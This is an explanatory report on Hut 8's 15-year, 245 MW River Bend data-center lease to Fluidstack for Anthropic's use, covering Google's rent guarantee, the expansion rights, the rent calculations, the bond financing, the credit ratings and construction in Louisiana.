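# Hut 8's River Bend data-center lease to Fluidstack for Anthropic, with Google's guarantee

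## The companies, the contracts and the rights to expand

On 17 December 2025, Hut 8, a company that built its business on bitcoin mining, leased a data center to Fluidstack, which runs large groups of AI computers for other firms. Hut 8 was building the data center at River Bend, a campus in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana. The lease covers 245 megawatts (MW) of capacity for 15 years, at a total rent of $7.0 billion. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, will use the computing power. Google promised to pay the rent if Fluidstack does not.

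AI developers need data centers to train their models and run them for customers. The industry measures these buildings by electric power rather than floor area, because power is usually the hardest thing to get. River Bend's 245 MW is roughly what 200,000 American homes draw on average. For years, AI companies mostly rented computing power from big cloud providers, including Google, that owned both the buildings and the machines inside. At River Bend, several companies divide the work that a single cloud provider used to do, with a separate contract for each part.

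### The four companies

Hut 8 is based in Miami and trades on the Nasdaq and Toronto exchanges. Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) describes it as a cryptocurrency miner shifting to AI data centers. Bitcoin miners run warehouses full of specialized computers that earn new coins by processing transactions, and their profits depend on cheap electricity in bulk. Miners therefore learn to find sites with large grid connections, which AI companies lack. Hut 8's release announcing the lease, *Hut 8 Signs 15-Year, 245 MW AI Data Center Lease* (2025), listed 19 sites in the United States and Canada and 1,020 MW of power under the company's management. The River Bend rent averages about $467 million a year, about twice Hut 8's revenue for the whole of 2025, which was $235.1 million according to New Project Media's *Hut 8 modifies project finance terms for River Bend project*.

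Fluidstack, the tenant, is a private company. Its law firm, Cooley, calls it an AI cloud platform in *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025), meaning that it sells computing power over the network to customers who do not want to run the machines themselves. It started by renting processors to startups and now serves much larger customers. Sacra's *Fluidstack Anchors Anthropic Data Centers* puts its fleet at more than 100,000 GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computing. It also lists long hosting agreements with Hut 8 and two other companies that began as bitcoin miners, TeraWulf and Cipher.

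In November 2025, five weeks before the River Bend lease, San Francisco-based Anthropic announced a plan to spend $50 billion on US data centers built with Fluidstack, beginning with sites in Texas and New York. James Bradbury, Anthropic's head of compute, called the Louisiana deal "an expansion of our existing work with Fluidstack". Hut 8 does not mention the $50 billion in its announcements, so it is unclear whether River Bend is part of that plan or in addition to it.

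Google owns a stake in Anthropic and sells it computing power, including access to the TPU (Tensor Processing Unit), an AI chip that Google developed with Broadcom. At River Bend, though, Google's only announced role is guarantor.

### Who has a contract with whom

Hut 8 owns the building and leases it to Fluidstack. Fluidstack runs the clusters inside, each made up of thousands of chips wired together so they can work on one job, and Anthropic uses them. Quartr's *Hut 8 (HUT) Partnership summary* (2025), a digest of Hut 8's conference call on the day of signing, also describes Anthropic as the primary customer and Fluidstack as the lessee and cluster operator, with Google as the financial backstop.

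Hut 8 published two releases that day, one for the lease and one for the wider plan. The lease release names Fluidstack and Google but not Anthropic. The other, *Hut 8 Announces AI Infrastructure Partnership with Anthropic and Fluidstack* (Hut 8, 2025), does not mention Google. The data center is being built for Anthropic, but Anthropic is not a party to the lease as Hut 8 announced it. If Anthropic stopped paying Fluidstack, Fluidstack would still owe Hut 8 the rent, and Hut 8 could turn to Google if Fluidstack did not pay. Neither release gives the price or length of the contract between Fluidstack and Anthropic, so less is public about it than about the other contracts, although it is the one that brings in money from the actual user.

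The lease is triple-net, which RTTNews' *Hut 8 Signs $7 Billion, 15-Year Data Center Lease With Fluidstack* describes as one "where the tenant pays most of the property's ongoing costs". The three "nets" are traditionally property tax, insurance and maintenance, which the tenant pays on top of the rent. Under an ordinary gross lease, the landlord pays these bills out of the rent and loses money if they rise. Here Fluidstack bears most of that risk, which makes Hut 8's income from the building much easier to predict.

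Fluidstack can renew the lease three times, for five years each, so it could stay for 30 years in all. When the lease was signed, Hut 8 and Fluidstack also expected to sign a separate agreement for the day-to-day operation of the data center, with a further Google guarantee for the payments under it.

Google's guarantee is called a "backstop". Google would cover the rent if Fluidstack failed to pay, but it owes nothing as long as Fluidstack pays, and the guarantee gives it no right to use the data center. Louisiana Economic Development's announcement, *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion Artificial Intelligence*, identifies Fluidstack as the tenant and Google as its support. The guarantee matters because the value of the lease depends on the tenant's ability to pay for 15 years. Fluidstack is a young company, while Google's parent, Alphabet, has one of the strongest credit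 ratings of any corporation.

The 245 MW that Fluidstack leases is IT capacity, the power available to the servers. The campus has to draw more than that from the grid, because cooling uses electricity and some is lost in transformers and wiring. Hut 8 secured 330 MW of utility capacity from Entergy Louisiana, the local power company, for this first phase. IT capacity at River Bend is thus about 74% of utility capacity, and treating the utility figure as IT capacity would overstate the power available to the servers by about a third.

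### How 245 megawatts became 2,295

According to the partnership release, Hut 8 "will develop and deliver" at least 245 MW and up to 2,295 MW of AI data center infrastructure for Anthropic. The upper figure, which is much larger than the one in the lease, is the sum of three tranches that differ greatly in how binding they are.

| Part of the partnership | Capacity | Running total | Between whom | Standing on 17 December 2025 |
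| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First phase at River Bend | 245 MW | 245 MW | Hut 8 and Fluidstack | Signed 15-year lease |
| Expansion at River Bend | up to 1,000 MW | 1,245 MW | Hut 8 and Fluidstack | Right of first offer, if the site gets more power |
| Other Hut 8 sites | up to 1,050 MW | 2,295 MW | Hut 8 and Anthropic | The two "may" study and develop sites together |

Only the 245 MW, about 11% of the advertised total, was under lease. For that part, Hut 8 must deliver the building and Fluidstack must pay for it.

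Fluidstack has a right of first offer on the next 1,000 MW. Under such a right, an owner who wants to lease out new space must approach the holder before anyone else. If the holder declines or the two cannot agree on a price, the owner is usually free to look for another tenant. An option would be worth much more, since it would let Fluidstack take the capacity on terms fixed in advance. A right of first refusal would let Fluidstack match another bidder's offer. Hut 8's releases do not give a price or deadline for the expansion, or the time Fluidstack would have to respond to an offer.

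The right also belongs to Fluidstack. The partnership release presents all 2,295 MW as capacity for Anthropic, but it grants the right of first offer to "the tenant", and neither release obliges Fluidstack to pass the extra capacity on to Anthropic. Fluidstack probably would, given how closely the two companies work together. For now, Anthropic has secured 245 MW of computing power in Louisiana, and the rest is a possibility.

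Fluidstack's right to expand by up to 1,000 MW of IT capacity is "subject to the expansion of power at the site", and the power figures published so far appear too low to fill it. Hut 8 said grid supply could increase by 1,000 MW of utility capacity. At the first phase's ratio of servers to grid power, that would run about 740 MW of IT equipment, and the full 1,000 MW would need about 1,350 MW of new supply. Louisiana Economic Development says the site can scale "up to 1,000 MW of utility capacity". If that total includes the first 330 MW, the remaining 670 MW would support only about 500 MW of servers. A denser or more efficient design could narrow the gap, but it would be hard to close it that way. The 1,000 MW of IT capacity is therefore best read as a ceiling on Fluidstack's right, not as a forecast of what Hut 8 will build.

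Hut 8's chief executive, Asher Genoot, told investors on the company's 25 February 2026 earnings call that "the power is there" and that the question was when, not if, New Project Media reported. In the same answer, he said delivery timelines were still to be settled with Entergy, and he discussed how much collateral Hut 8 would have to put up so that the utility's other customers do not bear the cost. His remarks are good evidence that the talks with Entergy were serious, but weaker evidence that Hut 8 had secured the power. Executives have reason to be upbeat on earnings calls, and Hut 8's own lease release lists limits on transmission and generation among the risks to the expansion.

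The terms for the last 1,050 MW are the loosest. Hut 8 and Anthropic "may jointly diligence and develop" that much capacity at Hut 8 sites other than River Bend, where "diligence" means investigating whether a site has the necessary land, permits and power. The release names no site, price or date. It calls the capacity "optional" but describes no right that Anthropic could insist on, as a legal option would provide. Hut 8 also does not promise to approach Anthropic first about this capacity, so on the published wording this part is weaker than the right of first offer. Unlike in the Louisiana arrangements, Anthropic deals with Hut 8 directly, and Fluidstack has no stated role.

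Hut 8 had many prospects to fill that last part, though few were far along. New Project Media puts Hut 8's development pipeline at 8,500 MW at the end of 2025. Of that, 5,185 MW was still being investigated, 1,755 MW was in exclusive talks, and 1,230 MW was under development. Only River Bend's 330 MW was under construction.

The total also mixes units. The partnership release describes the 2,295 MW as "utility capacity", but the 245 MW and the 1,000 MW in the sum are IT capacity, and the 1,050 MW has no label. In grid power, the total is 2,380 MW, counting 330 MW for the first phase, Hut 8's own figure of 1,000 MW for the expansion, and the 1,050 MW as utility capacity. About 14% of that was under lease, so by either count most of the headline figure was still an intention in December 2025.

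### Had anyone used the expansion rights by December 2026?

The three AI leases that Hut 8 announced in the year after the River Bend deal almost certainly added no capacity at the Louisiana campus. Readers can check this against the company's running totals.

In May 2026, Hut 8 leased 352 MW at Beacon Point, a campus in Texas, to a tenant it did not name. *Hut 8 Commercializes First Phase of 1 GW Beacon Point AI Data Center Campus* (Hut 8, 2026) put the company's total leased AI capacity at 597 MW, the sum of the 352 MW at Beacon Point and 245 MW at River Bend. A footnote adds that Fluidstack still held its right of first offer on the 1,000 MW at River Bend. In July, the same tenant leased another 352 MW at Beacon Point. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN reported a new total of 949 MW, including 704 MW in Texas, in *Hut 8签98亿AI数据中心15年大单 股价早盘涨5%* (2026). That still leaves 245 MW for River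 Bend.

On 1 December 2026, Hut 8 leased about 200 MW of utility capacity for 18 years to "a developer of frontier AI models", without naming the tenant or the site. The news outlet The Block placed the project at River Bend. CoinLab's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2B AI data center lease* (2026) repeats that location but notes that it is not in Hut 8's release. If The Block is right, Hut 8 has leased part of the expansion to a new tenant, and Fluidstack presumably had the chance to take that capacity and declined.

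According to secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), a machine-written summary of the company's stock-market filing, the 200 MW is already connected and energized. Reuters' *American Bitcoin shares jump on US$460 million Hut 8 mining-site deal* (2026) also refers to existing power capacity. CoinLab puts the utility capacity behind all of Hut 8's AI leases at 1,530 MW, of which only about 200 MW was live. The other 1,330 MW matches River Bend's 330 MW plus Beacon Point's 1,000 MW, so River Bend was among the sites still waiting for power.

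Hut 8 did have an operating site of the right size. On 27 November it told American Bitcoin, a mining company it controls and co-founded with Eric Trump and Donald Trump Jr., to clear its machines out of about 200 MW of space. Tomlin (2026), in *Hut 8 serves 'removal notice' to Trump-linked American Bitcoin*, says the space is "very likely" Vega, a Hut 8 mining site in Texas. AAP's *Hut 8 Energizes Vega Data Center* gives Vega's capacity as 205 MW. Hut 8 had not confirmed the location, but the published facts fit a vacated mining site, not River Bend.

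Without the December lease's $7.2 billion, the $35.4 billion that Hut 8 then reported for the base terms of all its AI leases falls to $28.2 billion. That is $1.6 billion more than the $26.6 billion CFi.CN reported in July, so the base term of some older lease had apparently gained value. With every renewal counted, however, the value of the older leases had hardly changed from about $68 billion. This is more consistent with renewal years being moved into a lease's base term than with a larger building.

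It is less clear whether Anthropic and Hut 8 had started on the 1,050 MW beyond River Bend. Hut 8 had leased all of Beacon Point, a gigawatt and probably most of what it had under development at the end of 2025, to a tenant it still had not named. That tenant could be Anthropic, since a direct lease with Hut 8 outside Louisiana is the sort of deal envisaged in the partnership release. Anthropic also fits the description of a developer of frontier AI models, but so do several of its competitors. If the tenant was not Anthropic, any large joint project would have to come from sites at a much earlier stage.

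## The rent and what Google guarantees

Fluidstack's rent at River Bend rises 3% every year, so it is well below the annual average of $467 million in the early years and well above it in the late ones. Hut 8 did not publish a schedule of payments, but one can be calculated from the 15-year total and the rate of increase, which it did publish.

### The rent, year by year

If Fluidstack pays R in the first year and the rent rises 3% a year, the 15 annual payments total R × (1.03¹⁵ − 1) ÷ 0.03, or about 18.6 times R. For the total to reach $7.0 billion, R has to be about $376 million, which rises to about $569 million in the fifteenth year. Landlords usually quote data-center rent per kilowatt of IT capacity per month, and the first-year rent is roughly $128 on that basis.

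| Lease year | Rent for the year | Per kilowatt per month | Total paid so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $376 million | $128 | $0.4 billion |
| 5 | $424 million | $144 | $2.0 billion |
| 10 | $491 million | $167 | $4.3 billion |
| 15 | $569 million | $194 | $7.0 billion |
| 30, if Fluidstack renews three times | $887 million | $302 | $17.9 billion |

All the figures in the table are calculated, not taken from the lease, as if all 245 MW opened on a single day. Hut 8 plans to finish the first data hall in the second quarter of 2027 and the others over the rest of that year.

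The last row helps explain why Hut 8 announced a lease value of about $17.7 billion with all three five-year renewals, two and a half times the base-term figure. Continuing the same 3% annual increase for 30 years gives $17.9 billion. The larger total is therefore mostly the same rent schedule extended by 15 years, with no sign of a big reset at renewal. Rounding accounts for most of the remaining difference.

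Fluidstack does not have to renew, and money due in the 2040s and 2050s is worth much less than money due in 2027. At a discount rate of 6% a year, close to what Hut 8 later paid to borrow against the rent, the base-term payments are worth about $4.4 billion on the day the lease begins. The renewal years add $10.7 billion to the headline total but just under $3 billion to that present value.

Hut 8 forecasts net operating income (NOI) of $6.9 billion over the base term. It defines NOI as lease revenue less the property costs that the tenant does not reimburse, which it expects to be only about 1% of the rent because the lease is triple-net. Profit will be much lower, because NOI does not deduct head-office costs, interest on debt or depreciation.

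The company also gives average NOI of $454 million a year, but dividing $6.9 billion by 15 gives $460 million. The gap is too big to be rounding, and Hut 8 does not explain it. The company may have averaged over slightly more than 15 years because the halls open at different times. At $454 million a year, earning $6.9 billion would take 15.2 years. New Project Media's *JP Morgan, Goldman Sachs to back Hut 8’s Louisiana data center*, a report on the investor call of 17 December 2025, gives a similar pair of figures for the full 30 years, $17.5 billion in total and $580 million a year. Those imply 30.2 years, although rounding could explain that difference.

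### What the guarantee covers

Hut 8 itself told investors that Google's backstop would cover the lease payments and "related pass-through obligations" for the 15-year base term. Pass-through costs are bills, such as electricity and insurance, that the landlord passes on to the tenant. The guarantee does not cover the renewal years, so unless Google agreed to extend it, Hut 8 would have only Fluidstack's promise to pay the $10.7 billion for those years.

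Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on the day of signing, identifies the parties more precisely. The tenant is a subsidiary of Fluidstack Ltd., and the guarantor is Google LLC, the main operating company within Alphabet. A parent company does not automatically owe its subsidiary's debts, and the filing does not mention a guarantee from Fluidstack Ltd., so Hut 8 may have no claim on the rest of Fluidstack. This makes Google's guarantee more important.

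According to the same filing, Google backs "all rent and certain other financial obligations under the lease agreement". This wording suggests that the guarantee covers the full $7.0 billion in rent but may not cover all the other costs. On the investor call, Hut 8's chief executive, Genoot, valued the pass-through costs at about $2 billion, which would bring the whole guarantee to roughly $9 billion, as New Project Media reported.

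That $2 billion, or $133 million a year, looks low if it has to cover all the electricity. A campus drawing its full 330 MW around the clock would use about 2.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the money would cover about 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with nothing left for insurance, property tax or maintenance. American industrial customers typically pay more than that for power alone. Genoot may have assumed a lower load or a cheap contract with Entergy, or Google may have agreed to cover only part of these costs. Outsiders cannot check because Hut 8 attached its press release and an investor presentation to the December filing, but not the guarantee.

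Hut 8 did not put a value on the further Google guarantee planned for the operations services agreement.

### When the guarantee starts

Google's guarantee very probably has no effect until the data center is running and the lease has begun. AskFuzz, a machine-written digest of a Business Standard article about five Fluidstack sites, including River Bend, states this most directly. The digest is weak evidence by itself, but better sources support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a study of how Anthropic's suppliers raise money, found that Google's backstop at Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's site in New York, takes effect when the corresponding lease begins. Wallstreetcn's *Google's Off-Balance Sheet Guarantees Surge Sixfold in Nine Months to $43.8 Billion* (2026), relaying reporting by The Information, described about ten projects with Google guarantees,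 none yet in force because the buildings were unfinished.

Before the lease begins, Fluidstack owes no rent, so Google has no rent to cover. Hut 8 and its lenders carry the risk that the building is never finished.

A construction delay would delay Google's guarantee but not cancel it. According to Wallstreetcn, the credit rating agency Fitch noted that neither party could end its obligations at River Bend because of a significant construction delay. This protects Hut 8 from the common risk that a tenant will use a missed construction deadline to get out of a lease it no longer wants.

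### If Fluidstack stops paying

Suppose Fluidstack's subsidiary fails five years into the lease. It has paid about $2.0 billion and has $5.0 billion of rent left to pay. In a US bankruptcy, a tenant can usually give up its lease, and the law caps what the landlord can claim for the remaining years. Without a guarantor, Hut 8 would have to find a new tenant at whatever rent it could get.

With the guarantee, Google would owe the lease payments, starting in this example with $436 million in the sixth year, and Hut 8's income would barely change. Wallstreetcn reported that Fitch expected Google to bear the full payments for the 15-year lease.

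If Fluidstack defaulted, Google would probably get the use of the building in return for its payments. Hut 8 has not mentioned such a right, but Alphabet (2026), describing its data-center backstops as a group in its quarterly report for the period to June, said that after a default "we retain the right to assume the underlying leases for internal use" or to sublet to others. Alphabet did not name River Bend or list any exceptions, so the right most likely applies there. Google could then run its own machines in the building or rent the space to Anthropic, which may well have kept up its own payments.

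The loss would depend on what the space was worth by then. If Google immediately sublet all of it for the same rent, it would lose almost nothing. If it could get only 70% of the rent, it would lose about $131 million in the sixth year and $1.5 billion over the remaining ten years.

Alphabet can end its backstops at some sites with a single termination payment, under specific conditions or after a set period. According to Epoch AI, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease at Lake Mariner or fund a termination payment that goes toward the project's debt. Fitch's reading suggests that Google can't end its River Bend guarantee this way.

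The lease could still end early. Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), on the bond that pays for the building, refers to a "Data Center Lease Termination Default". If one occurs, the issuer must offer to buy the bond back at face value. Hut 8 does not define the term in the filing or explain where the cash would come from. The bond's terms also limit changes to the lease and the guarantee, which gives bondholders some protection against a weaker guarantee from Google.

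### If Anthropic stops paying Fluidstack

Google guarantees Fluidstack's rent but not Anthropic's payments to Fluidstack, so if Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack would at first still have to pay Hut 8. It probably could not do that for long, because rent and pass-through costs would come to about $510 million in the first year, for a building planned around one customer. It would have to find another user quickly or pay from its own reserves. If it failed, the case above would apply, except that Anthropic would no longer be there to take the space.

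Google seems to have judged the risk this way from the start. When Alphabet's executives assess a guarantee, they look beyond Fluidstack's lease and consider how likely the end user is to default, according to people who spoke to The Information. Economically, the River Bend guarantee mostly exposes Google to the risk that Anthropic defaults, with Fluidstack's own money covering only a small first part of any loss.

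How much Google could lose depends on why Anthropic stopped paying. If Anthropic had lost customers to a competitor, the competitor would need computing power, and Google could fill the building. If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, the right to take over the lease would be worth little when Google needed it. Jordan Chalfin, head of technology research at the credit analysis firm CreditSights, told The Information that several factors reduce Google's exposure, including its right to take over scarce capacity. His argument holds if one company fails but is much weaker in a general slump, when several of the leases Google backs could fail together.

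### How Alphabet accounts for the risk

Alphabet records its data-center backstops as credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when someone else fails to pay. The most it could owe under all of them was $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 and $43.8 billion on 30 June 2026. That maximum shrinks as tenants pay their rent.

Alphabet does not break the total down by site, but the timing of its growth is consistent with a large guarantee at River Bend. The total was $6.5 billion at the end of September 2025, according to Wallstreetcn, and it grew by about $10.4 billion in the next quarter, when Hut 8 signed the lease. A $9 billion guarantee would account for most of that increase. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to Alphabet's annual accounts, reports a separate set of guarantees for power equipment, worth up to $5.7 billion at the end of 2025, which are unrelated to Fluidstack's rent.

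Alphabet's balance sheet showed a liability of $815 million for the backstops in June 2026, less than 2% of its maximum exposure. Alphabet estimates this fair value by weighting possible outcomes by their probability, taking into account the chance of default and its rights under the agreements. The liability had been $69 million six months earlier, and it grew far faster than the sums guaranteed. Most of the increase probably reflects the starting value of new guarantees rather than greater concern about the tenants, because Alphabet booked a loss of only $77 million on these contracts over the half-year.

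### TeraWulf, Cipher and what Google got in return

Google had already backed Fluidstack leases at two other former bitcoin miners in 2025, on different terms. In August it agreed to cover $1.8 billion of a $3.7 billion lease from TeraWulf and received 8% of the company's equity, as Fortune (2025) reported. In September it guaranteed $1.4 billion of a $3 billion lease from Cipher and got the right to buy 5.4% of that company, according to Bloomberg's *Google Backs Crypto Miner Deal In Rush for AI Data Centers* (2025).

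| | TeraWulf | Cipher | Hut 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of the deal | August 2025 | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| First lease term | 10 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| Rent over that term | $3.7 billion | $3.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Rent that Google guaranteed | $1.8 billion (49%) | $1.4 billion (47%) | $7.0 billion (100%) |
| Google's stake or right to shares | 8% | 5.4% | None |

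The table shows the deals as first announced. Google later added to its position at TeraWulf, where its warrants would give it 14% of the company, according to Wallstreetcn. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. If a Google guarantee helps a small developer borrow and build, the developer's share price should rise, and warrants give Google part of that gain.

At Hut 8, Google guaranteed about twice the share of the rent, for 50% longer, and received no warrants. According to the same account, Genoot told investors this on a conference call. The account is second-hand, but Hut 8 does not mention warrants in its filing on the lease either, and a right to several percent of the company would matter a great deal to its shareholders.

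Hut 8 does not seem to have accepted a lower rent in exchange for Google's guarantee. Cipher's lease covered 168 MW, according to Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining’s $1.4 billion secured notes at ‘BB-‘* (2025), so its rent averages about $149 per kilowatt per month. River Bend's averages about $147 over its first ten years. The two leases may divide costs differently, but there is no sign of a large discount in these figures. Neither Hut 8 nor Google has disclosed a fee for the guarantee, but Hut 8 may still have paid one in cash.

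Google probably benefits mainly by selling more of its own chips. Two people familiar with the company's decisions told The Information that Google has calculated internally that future revenue from TPUs will far exceed what it might owe on the leases. That would explain why Google offers guarantees, but not why Hut 8, unlike TeraWulf and Cipher, didn't have to give Google rights to shares. Hut 8 apparently got a better deal, which people with knowledge of the matter called an exception that Google was unlikely to repeat.

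Google's guarantee lowers developers' borrowing costs. Data-center projects with Google's backing borrow at a median of 7.1%, compared with 9.3% for cloud companies that rely on Nvidia chips, according to a Financial Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*. The guarantee probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two groups own different assets and run different businesses.

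Lenders still saw risk in the earlier projects that Google backed. TeraWulf's $3.2 billion bond drew more than $10 billion of orders, but Moody's and Fitch both rated it as junk, according to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). Fitch rated Cipher's bond lower still, citing "elevated completion risk", mainly because of the tight construction schedule. Hut 8's bond received an investment-grade rating in April 2026. Google's promise to pay all the rent must have helped, but it could not remove completion risk, because a rent guarantee does not help get a building finished.

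## How the building is paid for and built

Hut 8 had Fluidstack as a tenant in December 2025 but will not receive rent until the data center starts to open in 2027. Hut 8 borrowed against the future rent to pay for construction.

Hut 8 borrowed through a subsidiary, Hut 8 DC LLC, which is also the landlord in the lease. The subsidiary is a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold one set of assets and the debt that paid for them. It pays the builders with money borrowed from investors, then repays the investors from the rent once the halls open. Hut 8 keeps the remaining rent. The debt is non-recourse, so if the project fails, the investors can take the subsidiary and its assets but have no claim on the rest of Hut 8.

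### From a bank loan to a bond

In December 2025, Hut 8 planned to fund up to 85% of the cost with a construction loan from J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs. It expected to spend $9 million to $11 million per megawatt, or $2.45 billion in total at the midpoint. The banks would have lent up to about $2.08 billion of that, at an interest rate 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark rate for overnight loans secured by US government debt.

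Hut 8's finance chief, Sean Glennan, told investors that he preferred a loan because the company could draw the money as bills came in. A hypothetical $2.5 billion bond at 7%, by comparison, would cost $175 million a year in interest from the first day, New Project Media reported him as saying. He was aiming for a 5.5% interest rate on the loan. By February 2026 the plan had changed to borrowing 90% of the cost at 2.4 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark interest rate.

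In April a Hut 8 subsidiary sold $3.25 billion of bonds to institutional investors at a fixed interest rate of 6.192%, with the last payment due in November 2042. Hut 8's lawyers, Milbank (2026), put the loan-to-cost ratio at 95%, the highest ever for a bond of this kind.

The bond has the drawback Glennan had warned about, which is that interest runs on the whole sum from the start, at about $201 million a year, although the builders need the money only gradually. In return, Hut 8 fixed its rate for 16.5 years. A bank construction loan usually falls due within a few years, and the borrower then has to refinance it at whatever rate lenders then offer. The subsidiary also used the bond to return about $184 million that Hut 8 had already spent on the project, according to Hut 8 (2026).

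If the 95% refers to the full $3.25 billion, the project costs about $3.42 billion and Hut 8 has about $171 million of its own money left in it. Subtracting a reserve of roughly $370 million for debt payments leaves about $3.05 billion, or $12.5 million per megawatt, well above the December estimate. That remainder includes a substation and bond fees, and may include a margin for overruns. Hut 8 can collect any surplus once the data center is running.

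### Repaying $3.25 billion from the rent

The bond is fully amortizing, which means the subsidiary repays all the principal in installments, as with a standard home mortgage. It makes 30 payments, one every six months from May 2028. If the payments of principal and interest were all equal, they would total about $336 million a year, compared with first-year rent of about $376 million. The actual payments start lower and rise, according to the schedule in the bond contract attached to Hut 8's *Form 8-K* (2026).

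| Year | Interest | Principal | Total payment | Rent | Still owed at year-end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | $200 million | $86 million | $286 million | $376 million | $3.16 billion |
| 2032 | $172 million | $151 million | $323 million | $424 million | $2.66 billion |
| 2037 | $111 million | $264 million | $375 million | $491 million | $1.59 billion |
| 2041 | $32 million | $390 million | $423 million | $553 million | $0.23 billion |

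The principal comes from the contract. The other columns are calculated, with 2028 treated as the first year of the lease.

The total payment rises about 3% a year, as does the rent, so the rent is always about 1.3 times what the subsidiary owes. With equal payments, the margin would have been only 12% in the first year. The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Raises $3.25 Billion Debt at 6.192%* (2026), drawing on the offering documents, gives similar figures for the cash left after debt payments: more than $100 million a year in the early 2030s and about $129 million at the peak.

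Bondholders will receive about $5.1 billion from May 2028 onward, equal to 73% of the rent due over the base term. The subsidiary will owe more than half of the principal until November 2037. If Fluidstack failed after five years, about $2.7 billion would be outstanding, so Google's guarantee matters to the bondholders for most of the bond's life.

### Why the rating is only BBB−

S&P and Fitch both rated the bond BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. S&P rates Alphabet AA+, eight steps higher. The obvious explanation for the gap is completion risk, since Google's guarantee very probably provides no protection until the lease begins.

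S&P's concerns mostly support this. According to The Energy Mag, the agency cited the difficulty of construction, the need to open on schedule and the reliance on a single tenant. Only the last will remain once the building is running. S&P also gave the bond a positive outlook, meaning it may raise the rating, and a successful opening would be a natural reason to do so. But Fitch's outlook is stable, even though the halls are due within two years. If Fitch thought completion was all that held the rating down, a positive outlook would have made sense for it too.

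Other bonds for unfinished data centers also suggest that completion risk is only part of the answer, since the ratings of River Bend's bond and two others differ by up to four steps. Fitch rated Cipher's bond BB−, three steps below River Bend's, and Blockspace reported an interest rate of 7.125%. Google had guaranteed less than half of Cipher's rent, and the bond falls due in 2030, long before the lease will have paid for the building. Moody's rated the bond that Hut 8 sold for Beacon Point in June 2026 one step above River Bend's, according to Hut 8 (2026).

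Even after River Bend is finished, its bonds would probably not get Google's credit rating, because Google guarantees Fluidstack's obligations under the lease and has made no promise to the bondholders. If Fluidstack owed less rent because of a fire or a failure by Hut 8, Google would presumably owe less too.

### If the building is late

Each month that the whole data center is late would postpone about $31 million of rent, while about $17 million of interest would still accrue. The reserve is meant to cover that interest. It includes $293 million for the first three interest payments, through November 2027, plus about half of the amount due in May 2028. At 6.192%, those three payments come to about $310 million, so the subsidiary may need some early rent or other cash to make up the difference.

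Hut 8 plans to finish the last halls by the end of 2027, more than four months before the first principal payment. A delay of a few months in some halls should be manageable, because the others would already be earning rent. But if no hall had opened by May 2028, about a year behind schedule, the subsidiary would owe $142 million that month and have a reserve for only about half of it.

The bond is non-recourse, so Hut 8 would not have to make up the shortfall. It would have good reason to, though, because if it let the subsidiary default, it could lose its remaining investment, around $100 million a year in surplus rent and a building that should be free of this debt by the end of 2042.

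According to Fitch, neither side can terminate the lease over a significant construction delay. This only partly protects the bondholders. A delay would move the 15 years of rent later but leave the repayment dates unchanged, and rent received after November 2042 could not cover a payment due in 2028.

Cost overruns are a separate risk, and the builder bears some of it. In December the plan was for Jacobs, an engineering company, to manage engineering, procurement and construction, a role that usually leaves most of the cost risk with the owner. By April Jacobs had a design-build contract that made it responsible for everything from design to testing, according to King & Spalding (2026), the law firm that negotiated the contract for Hut 8. The bond contract also refers to a guaranteed maximum price. The builder normally pays any costs above such a cap, except those caused by changes the owner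 asks for or by certain events outside the builder's control.

The bond contract also covers early termination of the lease. It defines a termination fee as "any termination fee payable by the Tenant or Google" and sets out how the fee would be used to buy back bonds. Google may therefore be able to end its River Bend guarantee with a single payment, contrary to Fitch's reading of the deal. After a termination, the subsidiary would still owe interest but could defer principal payments until it signed a suitable new lease, or until 2042 at the latest, as long as it avoided a default linked to the termination.

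### Construction and power

Jacobs is building the data center, and Vertiv, working under Jacobs, is supplying the power and cooling equipment. The first phase has two buildings with more than half a million square feet. According to New Project Media, Genoot said in February 2026 that the first hall would open early in the second quarter of 2027, with another opening about every 60 days after that.

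The latest published accounts are from October 2026. Genoot and Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, held a groundbreaking ceremony on 5 October, although work was already under way in December 2025. WBRZ (2026), a Baton Rouge television station that toured the site on the day of the ceremony, reported that Hut 8 was aiming to finish in 2027.

No one has published a measure of the project's progress, such as the share of work completed, so it is hard to tell from outside whether it is on schedule. About 300 people were working on the site in early summer 2026, compared with an expected peak of about 1,200, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *West Feliciana is getting a $10M advance from Hut 8*. Most of the labor was therefore still to come, with less than a year until the first hall was due. Factory-built equipment can shorten the work on site, and Hut 8 said in December that it had secured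 the items with the longest delivery times.

Hut 8 will pay for the switchyard and power lines that bring in Entergy's 330 MW, according to Nolan Mckendry of The Center Square, a news service. He reports that officials do not expect Entergy to add those costs to its rate base, the investment it recovers through customers' bills. The bond also covers the project's substation. These commitments cover the grid connection and do not settle who would pay if Entergy had to build new power plants, which the parish president, Kenny Havard, called the thing to watch for on such projects. That question will matter more if Hut 8 goes ahead with the expansion.

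### What Louisiana gives and gets

Hut 8 expects a rebate of state and local sales tax on data-center equipment, under a 2024 state law, and support from Louisiana's Quality Jobs program. Local officials told Mckendry that the sales-tax benefit was hard to estimate. It could be very large, because the computers cost far more than the building. *West Feliciana Parish lands $12 billion AI data center*, published in 10/12 Industry Report in 2025, put the tenants' equipment at $10 billion and Hut 8's investment at $2.5 billion. On $10 billion of equipment, each percentage point of sales tax is worth $100 million.

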